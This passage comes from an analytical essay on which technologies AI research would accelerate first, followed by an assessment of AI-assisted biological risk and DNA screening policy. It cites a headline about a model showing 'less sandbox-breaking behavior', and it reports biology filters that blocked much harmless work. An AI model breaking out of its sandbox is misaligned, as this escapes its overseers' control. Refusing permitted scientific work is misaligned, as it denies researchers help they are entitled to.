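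Less extreme numbers can also reverse the order. The later technology overtakes the earlier one whenever the ratio of their acceleration factors exceeds the ratio of their distances, which is four in this example. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy guesses that AI could make pure mathematics about ten times as fast and commercial aviation about 1.4 times as fast. With those factors, the later technology would arrive after four years and the earlier one after about seven. But a technology that people finish before AI takes over research keeps its place in the order.

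Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, estimates that AI could speed up 90% of the work in mathematics but only 30% in aviation, where engineers still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators. He also expects AI to take over tasks where it takes little time or money to tell clearly whether an attempt has worked. This is a useful way to compare fields, because a computer can check some proofs in milliseconds, while testing a drug takes years.

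### Mathematics and software

Almost every step in pure mathematics is thinking or computation, so the field shows what AI research looks like when it hardly depends on laboratory work. In September 2026, OpenAI published a claimed solution to a case of the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for nearly 90 years. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, an unreleased model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it.

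On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, or about eleven for each group of results. The average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Nobody yet knows how many of the results are right. About 42% of the main ones came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and revised 14 others. These corrections affected about 2%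 of the manuscripts, but the share with errors could be higher because experts had not had time to read most of the rest. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Checking has become the slow step. If a human referee needed two working weeks for each manuscript, one person would take about 30 years to read all 722. Some manuscripts may need much longer than two weeks. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems.

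Lean removes much of this work, but a person still has to check that the code proves what the paper claims. Anders Hansen and his team at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier-Stokes does not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a genuine solution. The two may be different proofs. The same article describes a 1,147-page proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI announced this proof on 26 October and then withheld it while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders cannot count it as a result yet.

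Even with many errors, this greatly speeds up the search for proofs. The effect on mathematics as a whole is harder to judge, because mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true and use the method elsewhere. But an AI that can build on its own verified proofs may not need human understanding to keep going. If so, the machine-checked part of mathematics could advance much faster than the part people understand.

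Software has a similar advantage because most programs can be tested quickly, and AI already writes most of the new code at some AI companies. Some software takes longer to test, such as a new method for training large models or a control system for a power station. Mathematical results can also take time to become useful software. In October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any program can solve certain problems. A disproof would mean that faster methods may exist, but programmers would still need one that is fast enough to use.

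### Protein and genome design

Computers now do most of the work of designing a protein, which means choosing a sequence of amino acids that will fold into a useful shape. Researchers then have to make the DNA, put it into cells or a cell extract, and measure what the protein does, which usually takes days or weeks. Good simulations could often replace experiments in fields such as biochemistry and synthetic biology, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

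Such simulations depend on data from earlier research. AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from data that Duraisamy estimates took about 100,000 doctoral years of work to produce. AI weather forecasting similarly relied on more than 50 years of simulators and sensor readings. AI can therefore move very quickly where scientists have already done the experiments and stored the results. In a field without such a collection, somebody has to build one first, and much of that work can go only as fast as laboratory experiments allow.

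In 2026, Anthropic used its AI model, Claude, to search a huge existing collection of DNA sequences for unusual examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 copies of the model ran for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One copy found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR. Anthropic states in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

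Scripps News reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Anthropic estimates the search would have taken an experienced scientist weeks to months. If it would have taken six weeks, the agents were about 48 times as fast. But nobody knows what the enzyme system does. If finding out takes another two years of experiments, AI will have shortened the whole project by only about 5%. Bot Mutiny writes in the blog post *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) that human scientists do all the work in Anthropic's laboratory.

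Credit for finding the system is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that the team had also shared its research with Claude. Two mathematicians made a similar complaint about Navier-Stokes, alleging that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. If earlier human work influenced either result, the 21 or 88 hours leave out part of the time the discovery took. If Mestre's research had no influence, his team's four years of work would be some evidence that AI can independently repeat a specialist's finding very quickly.

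Genome design gives a cleaner measure, because the researchers made what the AI designed. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, starting from a well-studied natural virus with about 5,400 letters of DNA. They tested roughly 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A success rate of about 5% is good enough when each test needs only a dish of bacteria that grow overnight, since a laboratory can run hundreds at once, but it would be too low to be practical if every test needed a mouse colony. These viruses also have very small genomes, and nobody has shown that the method works for a bacterium, which has about a thousand times as much DNA.

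Automated laboratories could speed up the testing itself. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 chose mixtures for making a protein without living cells, and robots carried out the reactions. People still prepared ingredients and loaded the machines. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making the protein by about 40%. The rounds averaged about 6,000 mixtures, far more than a person could pipette, but the model could learn from the results only six times. More robots could test more mixtures in each round, but the reactions would take just as long.

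Automation can also produce results faster than people can confirm them, as it can in mathematics. The team running the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, first reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined the measurements and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials.

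### Drugs and clinical trials

AI does well at the early steps of drug research, such as designing a molecule and predicting how the body will absorb it. Making and testing the drug still takes slow physical work.

Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further in testing than most AI-designed drugs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from that protein to a candidate drug. Animal tests and early human trials then took nearly four years to produce the first results on whether the drug might work. Those results came from a trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025, in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 with the placebo. Each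 of these groups had fewer than 20 people, so the difference could easily shrink in a larger trial.

Patients took the drug for only a small part of those four years. Animal safety tests, permissions and recruitment took up much of the rest, and better planning could shorten some of it. The biology still sets a minimum, because the scarring progresses so slowly that a large trial normally follows patients for a year.

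*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had finished the first stage of human testing, which mainly concerns safety. Of these, 21 had succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In the second stage, which tests whether a drug works, four out of ten succeeded, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that AI has so far become better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will treat a disease.

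AI could still deliver the first successful drug much sooner by supplying more candidates at once. Suppose each attempt takes six years and has a 10% chance of success. A laboratory that tries one drug after another will wait 60 years on average for a success. If AI provides 50 good candidates and there is enough money to test them all at once, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeds after six years. That is ten times faster, even though each trial takes just as long. The calculation assumes that the candidates fail for separate reasons. If all 50 target the same protein and that protein turns out not to affect the disease, they will all fail.

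Testing more drug candidates would still not produce an answer in less than six years, however. To get one sooner, AI would have to shorten the trials themselves, by finding drugs with much larger effects or early signs in the blood that reliably predict recovery. Researchers would need to follow some patients for years before they could trust such a sign, although old trial data might already contain some of the evidence.

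### Robots and drones

In robotics, MacAskill and Moorhouse separate the problem of control, or making a robot move as flexibly as a person, from the problem of cost. They see control mainly as a software problem, so an intelligence explosion would help directly. Today's general-purpose robots are very clumsy, but robotic hardware can move precisely when a person controls it. A surgical robot operated this way can peel a quail egg without damaging the membrane inside.

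Drone racing shows how quickly software can improve when a simulator is accurate enough. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann et al., 2023) describes a system that trained on 23 days' worth of simulated flying in 50 minutes, then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi using a single forward-facing camera.

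Flying a drone through gates suits simulation because the drone mostly touches air and engineers can describe its motion well. A robot that folds laundry or assembles a pump has to handle objects that bend, slip and jam. Simulators are much worse at reproducing this, so developers may need to collect a lot of experience from real robots. But unlike a patient in a clinical trial, a robot can practise all day, and thousands of robots can share what they learn.

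The cost of a robot depends on how many robots people have made. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare robots with solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. The price therefore fell by about 27% each time capacity doubled. If robots followed the same curve, their price would fall tenfold once the total number made had grown about 150-fold. That would take about seven years if the total doubled every year, but less than two if it doubled every three months.

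Small drones are already cheap and plentiful. Ukraine made roughly two million in 2024, so existing manufacturers could adopt better software almost at once. Insect-sized drones are further off because a tiny battery stores very little energy, and many agile laboratory versions have drawn their power through a wire. AI can help search for better batteries, but somebody has to make them and charge them hundreds of times to see whether they last.

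Robotics also affects the other fields, because once cheap robots can do ordinary laboratory work, people can run far more experiments in biology and materials science at the same time. The harder robots are to control, the longer the physical fields will take to catch up with the computational ones, and the longer human technicians will limit how many of AI's ideas anyone can test.

### Atomically precise manufacturing

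Opinions about molecular manufacturing differ partly because people mean different things by it. In the weaker sense, it already exists in nature. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and join amino acids in the order they specify. In 1981, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed designing new proteins as parts for molecular machines, then using those machines to build better ones out of other materials. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he described the factories this might lead to, with stiff, diamond-like gears and arms that place reactive molecules one at a time.

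AI has already made the start of this route much easier. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer, and in 2025 his laboratory reported enzymes designed from scratch that carry out a multi-step reaction. His group had earlier built protein rings that fit around protein axles, but these parts turn only because heat jostles them. Nobody has yet powered them to turn in a chosen direction and do useful work.

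The later stages would have to happen in order, since each generation of machines makes the next. Suppose there are five generations, and each takes 20 rounds of designing, making and testing. If a round takes three months, as we'll assume it does now, the programme takes 25 years. If AI makes design instant and automated laboratories do the making and testing in two weeks, it takes just under four. The protein route would then fit within the first decade after AI takes over research, though one generation that needs unfamiliar laboratory equipment could add years.

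Critics of Drexler's stronger designs question whether they would work at all. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that an arm small enough to place single atoms would need "fingers" too fat to fit in the available space, and that these would stick to the atoms they carried. Drexler answered that his designs need no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes show that molecules can guide reactions precisely. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, where they could not make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Living things show that precise assembly is possible, but they are poor evidence for the diamond-like factory.

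The physicist Richard Jones, in *Rupturing the Nanotech Rapture* (2008), objects that designers of tiny gears have borrowed ideas from large-scale engineering that do not suit such small parts. At that scale, surfaces stick together and heat makes everything shake. The atoms on the surface of a small diamond gear might also rearrange and spoil its shape. He thinks cells work at this scale because they use soft parts and exploit the shaking.

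Some of this disagreement is about quantities that people can calculate. A part held in place with stiffness k shakes by a typical distance of

x = √(k_B T / k)

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, much less than the 0.15 nanometres between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. This is why Drexler wants stiff materials. A part that is a hundred times softer shakes by about 0.2 nanometres and could easily put a molecule in the wrong place. So shaking alone does not rule out the stiff designs. It does make it hard to use soft protein machines to build them, and Jones's worries about friction and unstable surfaces remain.

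In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded in *A Matter of Size* that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate molecular manufacturing systems would eventually be. AI could improve these predictions well before anyone builds such a system. Better simulations might show within months whether a particular gear would hold together. They would be much more convincing for single parts than for a whole factory, where rare errors could build up. People would therefore learn early whether the strong version of molecular manufacturing deserves serious attention, even if the machines came late.

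### Whole brain emulation

In brain emulation, tracing the neurons in the scans and running the model are largely computation, and AI already does most of the tracing. But scanning requires microscopes and very thin slices of brain, and learning how neurons behave requires recordings from living tissue.

Scientists mapped the 302 neurons of a small worm in 1986. A map of a whole fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons, followed in 2024. In 2025, the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, with about half a billion connections. Imaging that sample took nearly six months. A human brain has roughly 1.2 million times the volume, so the same equipment would need about 600,000 years to image one. Finishing within a year would require about 600,000 copies of that equipment, or much faster microscopes.

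*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli et al.) puts the cost of mapping one neuron at about $16,500 for the worm and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mapping the 86 billion in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. For a human map to cost less than $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to about one cent, another 10,000-fold drop, compared with about 165-fold between the worm and the zebrafish. AI can remove much of the remaining cost of checking the traces by hand, but the price of microscopes and slicing then sets the minimum.

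Even a complete map of a brain's wiring might not be enough to model it. Researchers have had the worm's wiring map for 40 years, but nobody has built a model that behaves like the worm in general. The map does not directly give the strength of each connection or the effects of chemicals that spread between neurons. Models of the fly brain have done better at limited tasks, such as predicting which neurons take part in feeding. Researchers could test whether a map is enough by using it to predict an animal's behaviour and checking the prediction against what the animal does. AI would make many of these tests cheaper in worms, flies and fish. If the predictions fail, researchers will need detailed recordings from inside living brains. In humans, that might require probes so small that building them depends on advances in nanotechnology.

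Amodei's guess that emulation would come more than ten years after powerful AI therefore seems reasonable for human brains. Mouse brain emulation could come much earlier, and so could neuromorphic AI, which only borrows from the brain's design.

### The fields compared

In the table, "early" means within about three years of AI taking over most research, and "late" means more than ten. These are judgements about when somebody first makes the technology work. Approval and mass production would take additional time. A technology that is already close, such as a drug in its final trial, can arrive early even in a slow field.

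Better control software for drones will almost certainly come before human brain emulation, because it needs no new factories and people can test it the day it is written. It is much harder to say whether general-purpose robots will come before a new class of medicines, since both fall in the middle of the order. Atomically precise manufacturing is the least certain entry. Its strong version could come late, never, or surprisingly soon after a success with proteins.

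| Field | Main physical constraint | Evidence so far | Place in the order | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and software | Computing power, and experts' time to check results | 722 manuscripts in one release, with Lean proofs for about 42% of the main results | Early | High |
| Protein and genome design | Making and testing the designs, and collecting data where little exists | 16 working viruses from about 300 designs; an enzyme system found in 21 hours, with disputed credit and unknown function | Early where a test takes days, later for effects on whole animals | Fairly high |
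| Drugs | Time in animals and patients | Rentosertib took about 18 months to design and nearly four more years to reach a first result in 71 patients | Candidates early, proven drugs in the middle | Fairly high |
| Small drones | Batteries and factory output | AI pilots have beaten human champions, and factories already make millions of drones | Early | High |
| General-purpose robots | Practice with real objects, and factory output | Capable machinery but clumsy control | Middle | Low |
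| Atomically precise manufacturing | Several generations of tools, each needed to make the next | Designed enzymes and unpowered protein rotors, but no general assembler | Protein machines in the middle, diamond-like factories late if they work at all | Low |
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning, and recordings from living brains | A complete fly map and one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, but no general emulation even of a worm | Late for humans | Fairly high |

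## Dangerous biology before transformative AI

The argument for governing only AI assumes that transformative AI will arrive before the other powerful technologies. For biology, this is already partly false. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can rebuild a virus from synthetic DNA, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* points out, so some of the danger came long before any useful AI. The danger has been limited so far because few people have the skill, and even experts find it very hard to improve on natural pathogens.

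AI could weaken these limits in two ways. General chat models, which learn mostly from text, could help people with little training make a known pathogen. Biological design tools, which learn from DNA or protein data, could help experts make a new one. Neither requires AI that can do research in general. Chan and colleagues think that AI could surpass people in narrow fields long before it does so in all fields. They also warn that models with strong biological abilities might arrive before adequate safeguards against misuse.

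### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct evidence about chat models comes from a randomised laboratory trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them internet access and the best chat models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only internet access. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

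Participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempted five tasks that resemble the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus that causes no known disease. Everyone got safety training and a four-hour lesson in using chat models, but no instructions for the tasks and no help from staff. The judges did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 AI users did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). With so few successes, we can conclude little about which group did better, and two more successes among the AI users would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI users' success rate to the other group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that the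 chance of finishing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so very few people finish and one or two lucky participants can change the result.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% of people would finish without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would have meant about 12% of AI users finishing instead of under 7%, which would be an important difference for misuse risk.

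The results for single tasks look slightly better for AI. People using it had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of them succeeded, about six days sooner, compared with 55% of people without it. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even a lower chance of success. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was about 86%. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing the results.

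A 1.4-fold gain at each stage could still compound. Someone with a 50% chance of completing each of five stages has about a 3% chance of completing them all, and raising each chance to 70% increases that to 17%. But the trial showed little sign of this. The same model estimated only a 1.3-fold gain for the three core tasks together, again with an interval that includes no effect.

### Whether newer models would help more

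All the models in the trial date from August 2025 or earlier, and they clearly caused some of the failures. Researchers at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026). They looked at a planning step that needs only a computer, where a good chat model should be most useful.

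Of the 60 AI users who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 users went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original count implied.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. If all 60 people had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have completed this task, twice as many as actually did. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench, and it covers only one of the three core tasks. Still,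 some of what looked like a lack of manual skill was the result of bad advice, and the advice improves with each new model.

Only another trial could show how large the gain is now. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that this trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. Developers release new models every month or two, so the results of even a faster trial would mostly apply to models that people had stopped using.

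Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial was also easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, some tasks were simpler than the real ones, and nobody had to combine the stages into one project. So the trial may underestimate how much today's AI helps and overestimate how close a novice is to making a virus.

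### High scores on written tests

Models do far better on written tests. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers practical problems, such as why an experiment went wrong and what to change next. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts took portions of it and averaged 22%, while the latest models score between 55% and 61%. In a study by the AI company Scale AI, novices using chat models scored 28%, which is higher than the experts but only about half what the models score alone.

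Users' difficulty in getting useful help from the models may explain much of the disappointing laboratory result. A novice often doesn't know what to ask, or can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. This could change quickly if people get better at using AI, or if the AI needs less direction.

The test still measures answers without requiring anyone to carry anything out. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, describes the test as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. Scores from different developers are also hard to compare. Beam's developers, for example, used only the 107 questions without images, out of the 279 they count in the full test.

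Choosing what to do next seems to be harder for AI than answering questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI systems the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories up to the moment of a decision, and asked for the next step. The two best systems met about 41% of the criteria, which came from the laboratories' actual decisions. This was a company's own test, with 20 tasks and one attempt at each. A one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the system had the necessary knowledge.

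Because a trained scientist can supply such hints and a novice can't, chat models may be more dangerous when used by people with some expertise than the trial of novices suggests. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

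### The developers' own thresholds

AI companies decide for themselves, largely from their own tests, when a model is capable enough in biology to need special safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, its level for models that could meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and was applying the level as a precaution.

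Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the upper, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, places the model between the two, "with some uncertainty". A second *System Card* (2026), published three weeks later for Claude Opus 5.5, also places that model between them, because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

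*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's account of its November 2026 models, quotes from one of the expert tests behind the CB-2 verdict. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on research problems, including one about bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. It seems to save experts a lot of time without giving them a workable plan for something new.

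Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would count as reaching it. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, he also objects to a change in the threshold, which used to cover any significant help to people trying to make new weapons and now covers only the replacement of scarce, world-class expertise. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this update among the changes to its policy. His objection is fair, because an attacker who already has a good virologist might gain more from ordinary help with the many other tasks a project involves. The change may therefore be part of the reason no model has reached CB-2.

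The lower threshold matters more for the question of order. Anthropic thinks its models can already help people make known weapons but are still well below its human researchers at AI research. By the company's account, then, this danger has come before transformative AI.

### Design tools for experts

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, found that biological design tools could design fairly simple things, such as toxins and other single molecules. No tool could design a new virus from scratch, and nobody had the data to train one that could. Somebody also has to make and test any design, and the report described this physical work as a remaining bottleneck.

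Six months later, King and colleagues released their AI-written bacteriophage genomes. These complete, working genomes went further than the Academies' report might have led people to expect, though the AI had started from a natural virus. The team could also test its designs quickly and safely on bacteria. An attacker could not use such a test to learn how a new human virus would spread through a population, and researchers have little data for training an AI to predict it.

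The developers of the underlying genome models had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. This exclusion is a safety technology in Sandbrink and colleagues' sense, because it changes the dangerous tool itself. It is fragile, because anyone can download the models and somebody might train them further.

Design tools may also be harder to govern than chat models because more groups can build them. Chat models improve mainly with enormous amounts of computing power, which only a few companies can afford. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* notes that a relatively small model can design new bacteriophages if it has good enough genetic data. Rules for the largest AI companies could therefore miss a university group or a small firm with a dangerous tool. Restricting access to the most sensitive data might do more, but only for data that isn't already published.

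For now, there is much stronger evidence that AI could help make known pathogens than that it could design more dangerous ones. But the phage work shows how quickly judgments about what AI can't do can become outdated.

### The case that physical skill remains the limit

Many biologists doubt that any of this matters much until AI can help with hands-on laboratory skills. About 94% of the people in the trial failed, even with a laboratory and supplies provided, and those who used AI more were no better at growing cells. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single chat model, presumably because videos show good technique. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that releasing a deadly agent is far less simple than the written steps suggest.

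In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but as far as anyone knows, its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin hurt nobody. Besides technical skill, an attacker needs a motive, materials and the luck not to be caught. This may be why forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a future trial showing a fivefold benefit from technical help with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

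This is a good argument about complete beginners, and it probably explains why nothing terrible has happened yet, but it gives little reason to worry less about people who already have the skill. It is also less convincing as a forecast. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it. The reanalysis found that many failures at another task began with a bad plan.

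Robots could also do some of the manual laboratory work. In the experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 chose the mixtures and an automated laboratory made them. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that people still chose the goal and set the limits, and that the biggest improvement came when they also supplied better ingredients. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told Buntz she doesn't think laboratory experiments will ever become unnecessary. She may well be right, but a customer who sends instructions to a robotic laboratory needs much less manual skill than one who does the experiments by hand. Such laboratories will need to check who their customers are and what those customers want made.

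Physical skill is a real barrier, but it seems to be getting lower. Nobody knows how fast, and it would be rash to assume it will last until transformative AI arrives.

### Choices about order that people are making now

If the danger comes first, people can't wait for transformative AI to do the protective work. The longer the interval, the more this matters. Suppose that wider access to dangerous biology adds a 1% chance (an invented figure) of a catastrophic outbreak each year. If transformative AI arrives in two years and can deal with the problem, the total risk is about 2%. If it takes 15 years, the total is about 14%. Because the risk builds up over time, it is a state risk in Bostrom's sense, and people who expect AI progress to be slow should worry about it most.

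AI already offers some help against biological threats. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, calls for at least as much attention to AI's protective uses as to its threats. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to speed up work on medicines and vaccines. Vaccines may not keep up with engineered viruses, but people can make dangerous biological work harder to do in the meantime.

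AI developers can control who gets the most capable models first. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to a weaker model. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. Vaccine developers can therefore have the strongest help before the general public does. This is a form of sequencing, but it orders users' access rather than the arrival of technologies.

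Such filters also hinder legitimate scientists. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's safeguards so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). If the looser filter still catches the dangerous requests, most of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work. Fable 5.2 blocks about 40% fewer biology requests than the version before it, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). These safeguards don't cover models that people can download and alter. If those models trail the best restricted ones by a year, the safeguards delay access to dangerous capabilities by about a year.

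DNA synthesis screening works at the physical stage, before a supplier makes the DNA that a customer orders. The supplier compares the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins and checks who the customer is. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, writes that responsible suppliers already do this but can lose orders to firms that don't. He also warns that the comparison becomes less reliable when AI designs sequences unlike any found in nature. Before good design tools are common, suppliers will need screening that predicts what a sequence does.

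On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced its 2024 DNA screening rules with a stricter policy. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers, which have to screen every order of 50 letters or more. Machines that make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

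Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt, however. This is a serious gap, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to use federal funding. It matters less if suppliers choose to screen everyone, as many already do, but an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't.

Bills in both houses of Congress would close the gap. The Senate version would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory. A national law would still leave out foreign suppliers, but Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that many would adopt the American rules to keep selling to American customers.

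The swamping argument is weak here. The White House ordered the new screening policy in May 2025, issued it 15 months late, and will not have it fully in force until October 2027. Most of those 29 months are taken up by agreeing on, writing and phasing in the rules, which faster research would not have shortened much. In the same period, Active Site ran its trial, AI generated its first working virus genomes, and Anthropic concluded that its models had passed the lower biological threshold.

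NTI wants Congress to pass a law early in the session that begins in January 2027, with binding rules within a year after that. The rules for private buyers would then be due by early 2028. By mid-2028, AI could be carrying out months-long AI research projects on its own, according to a tentative extrapolation that Chan and colleagues report.

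## Whether protection keeps pace with danger

Most kinds of protection, like the new American rules on DNA screening, take time to put into practice. A remedy protects nobody until people have made it, delivered it and started using it, and faster research doesn't automatically speed up those steps. So even if AI speeds up research on a danger and its remedy by the same factor, the danger gains an advantage.

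### The lead and the lag

The protective lead is how far a protective technology is ahead of the danger it answers, measured in years of progress at today's pace. The deployment lag is the calendar time between inventing the protection and having it in wide use. If research runs k times as fast as today, a lead of L years lasts only L/k calendar years. Protection is in place in time only if

L / k ≥ deployment lag

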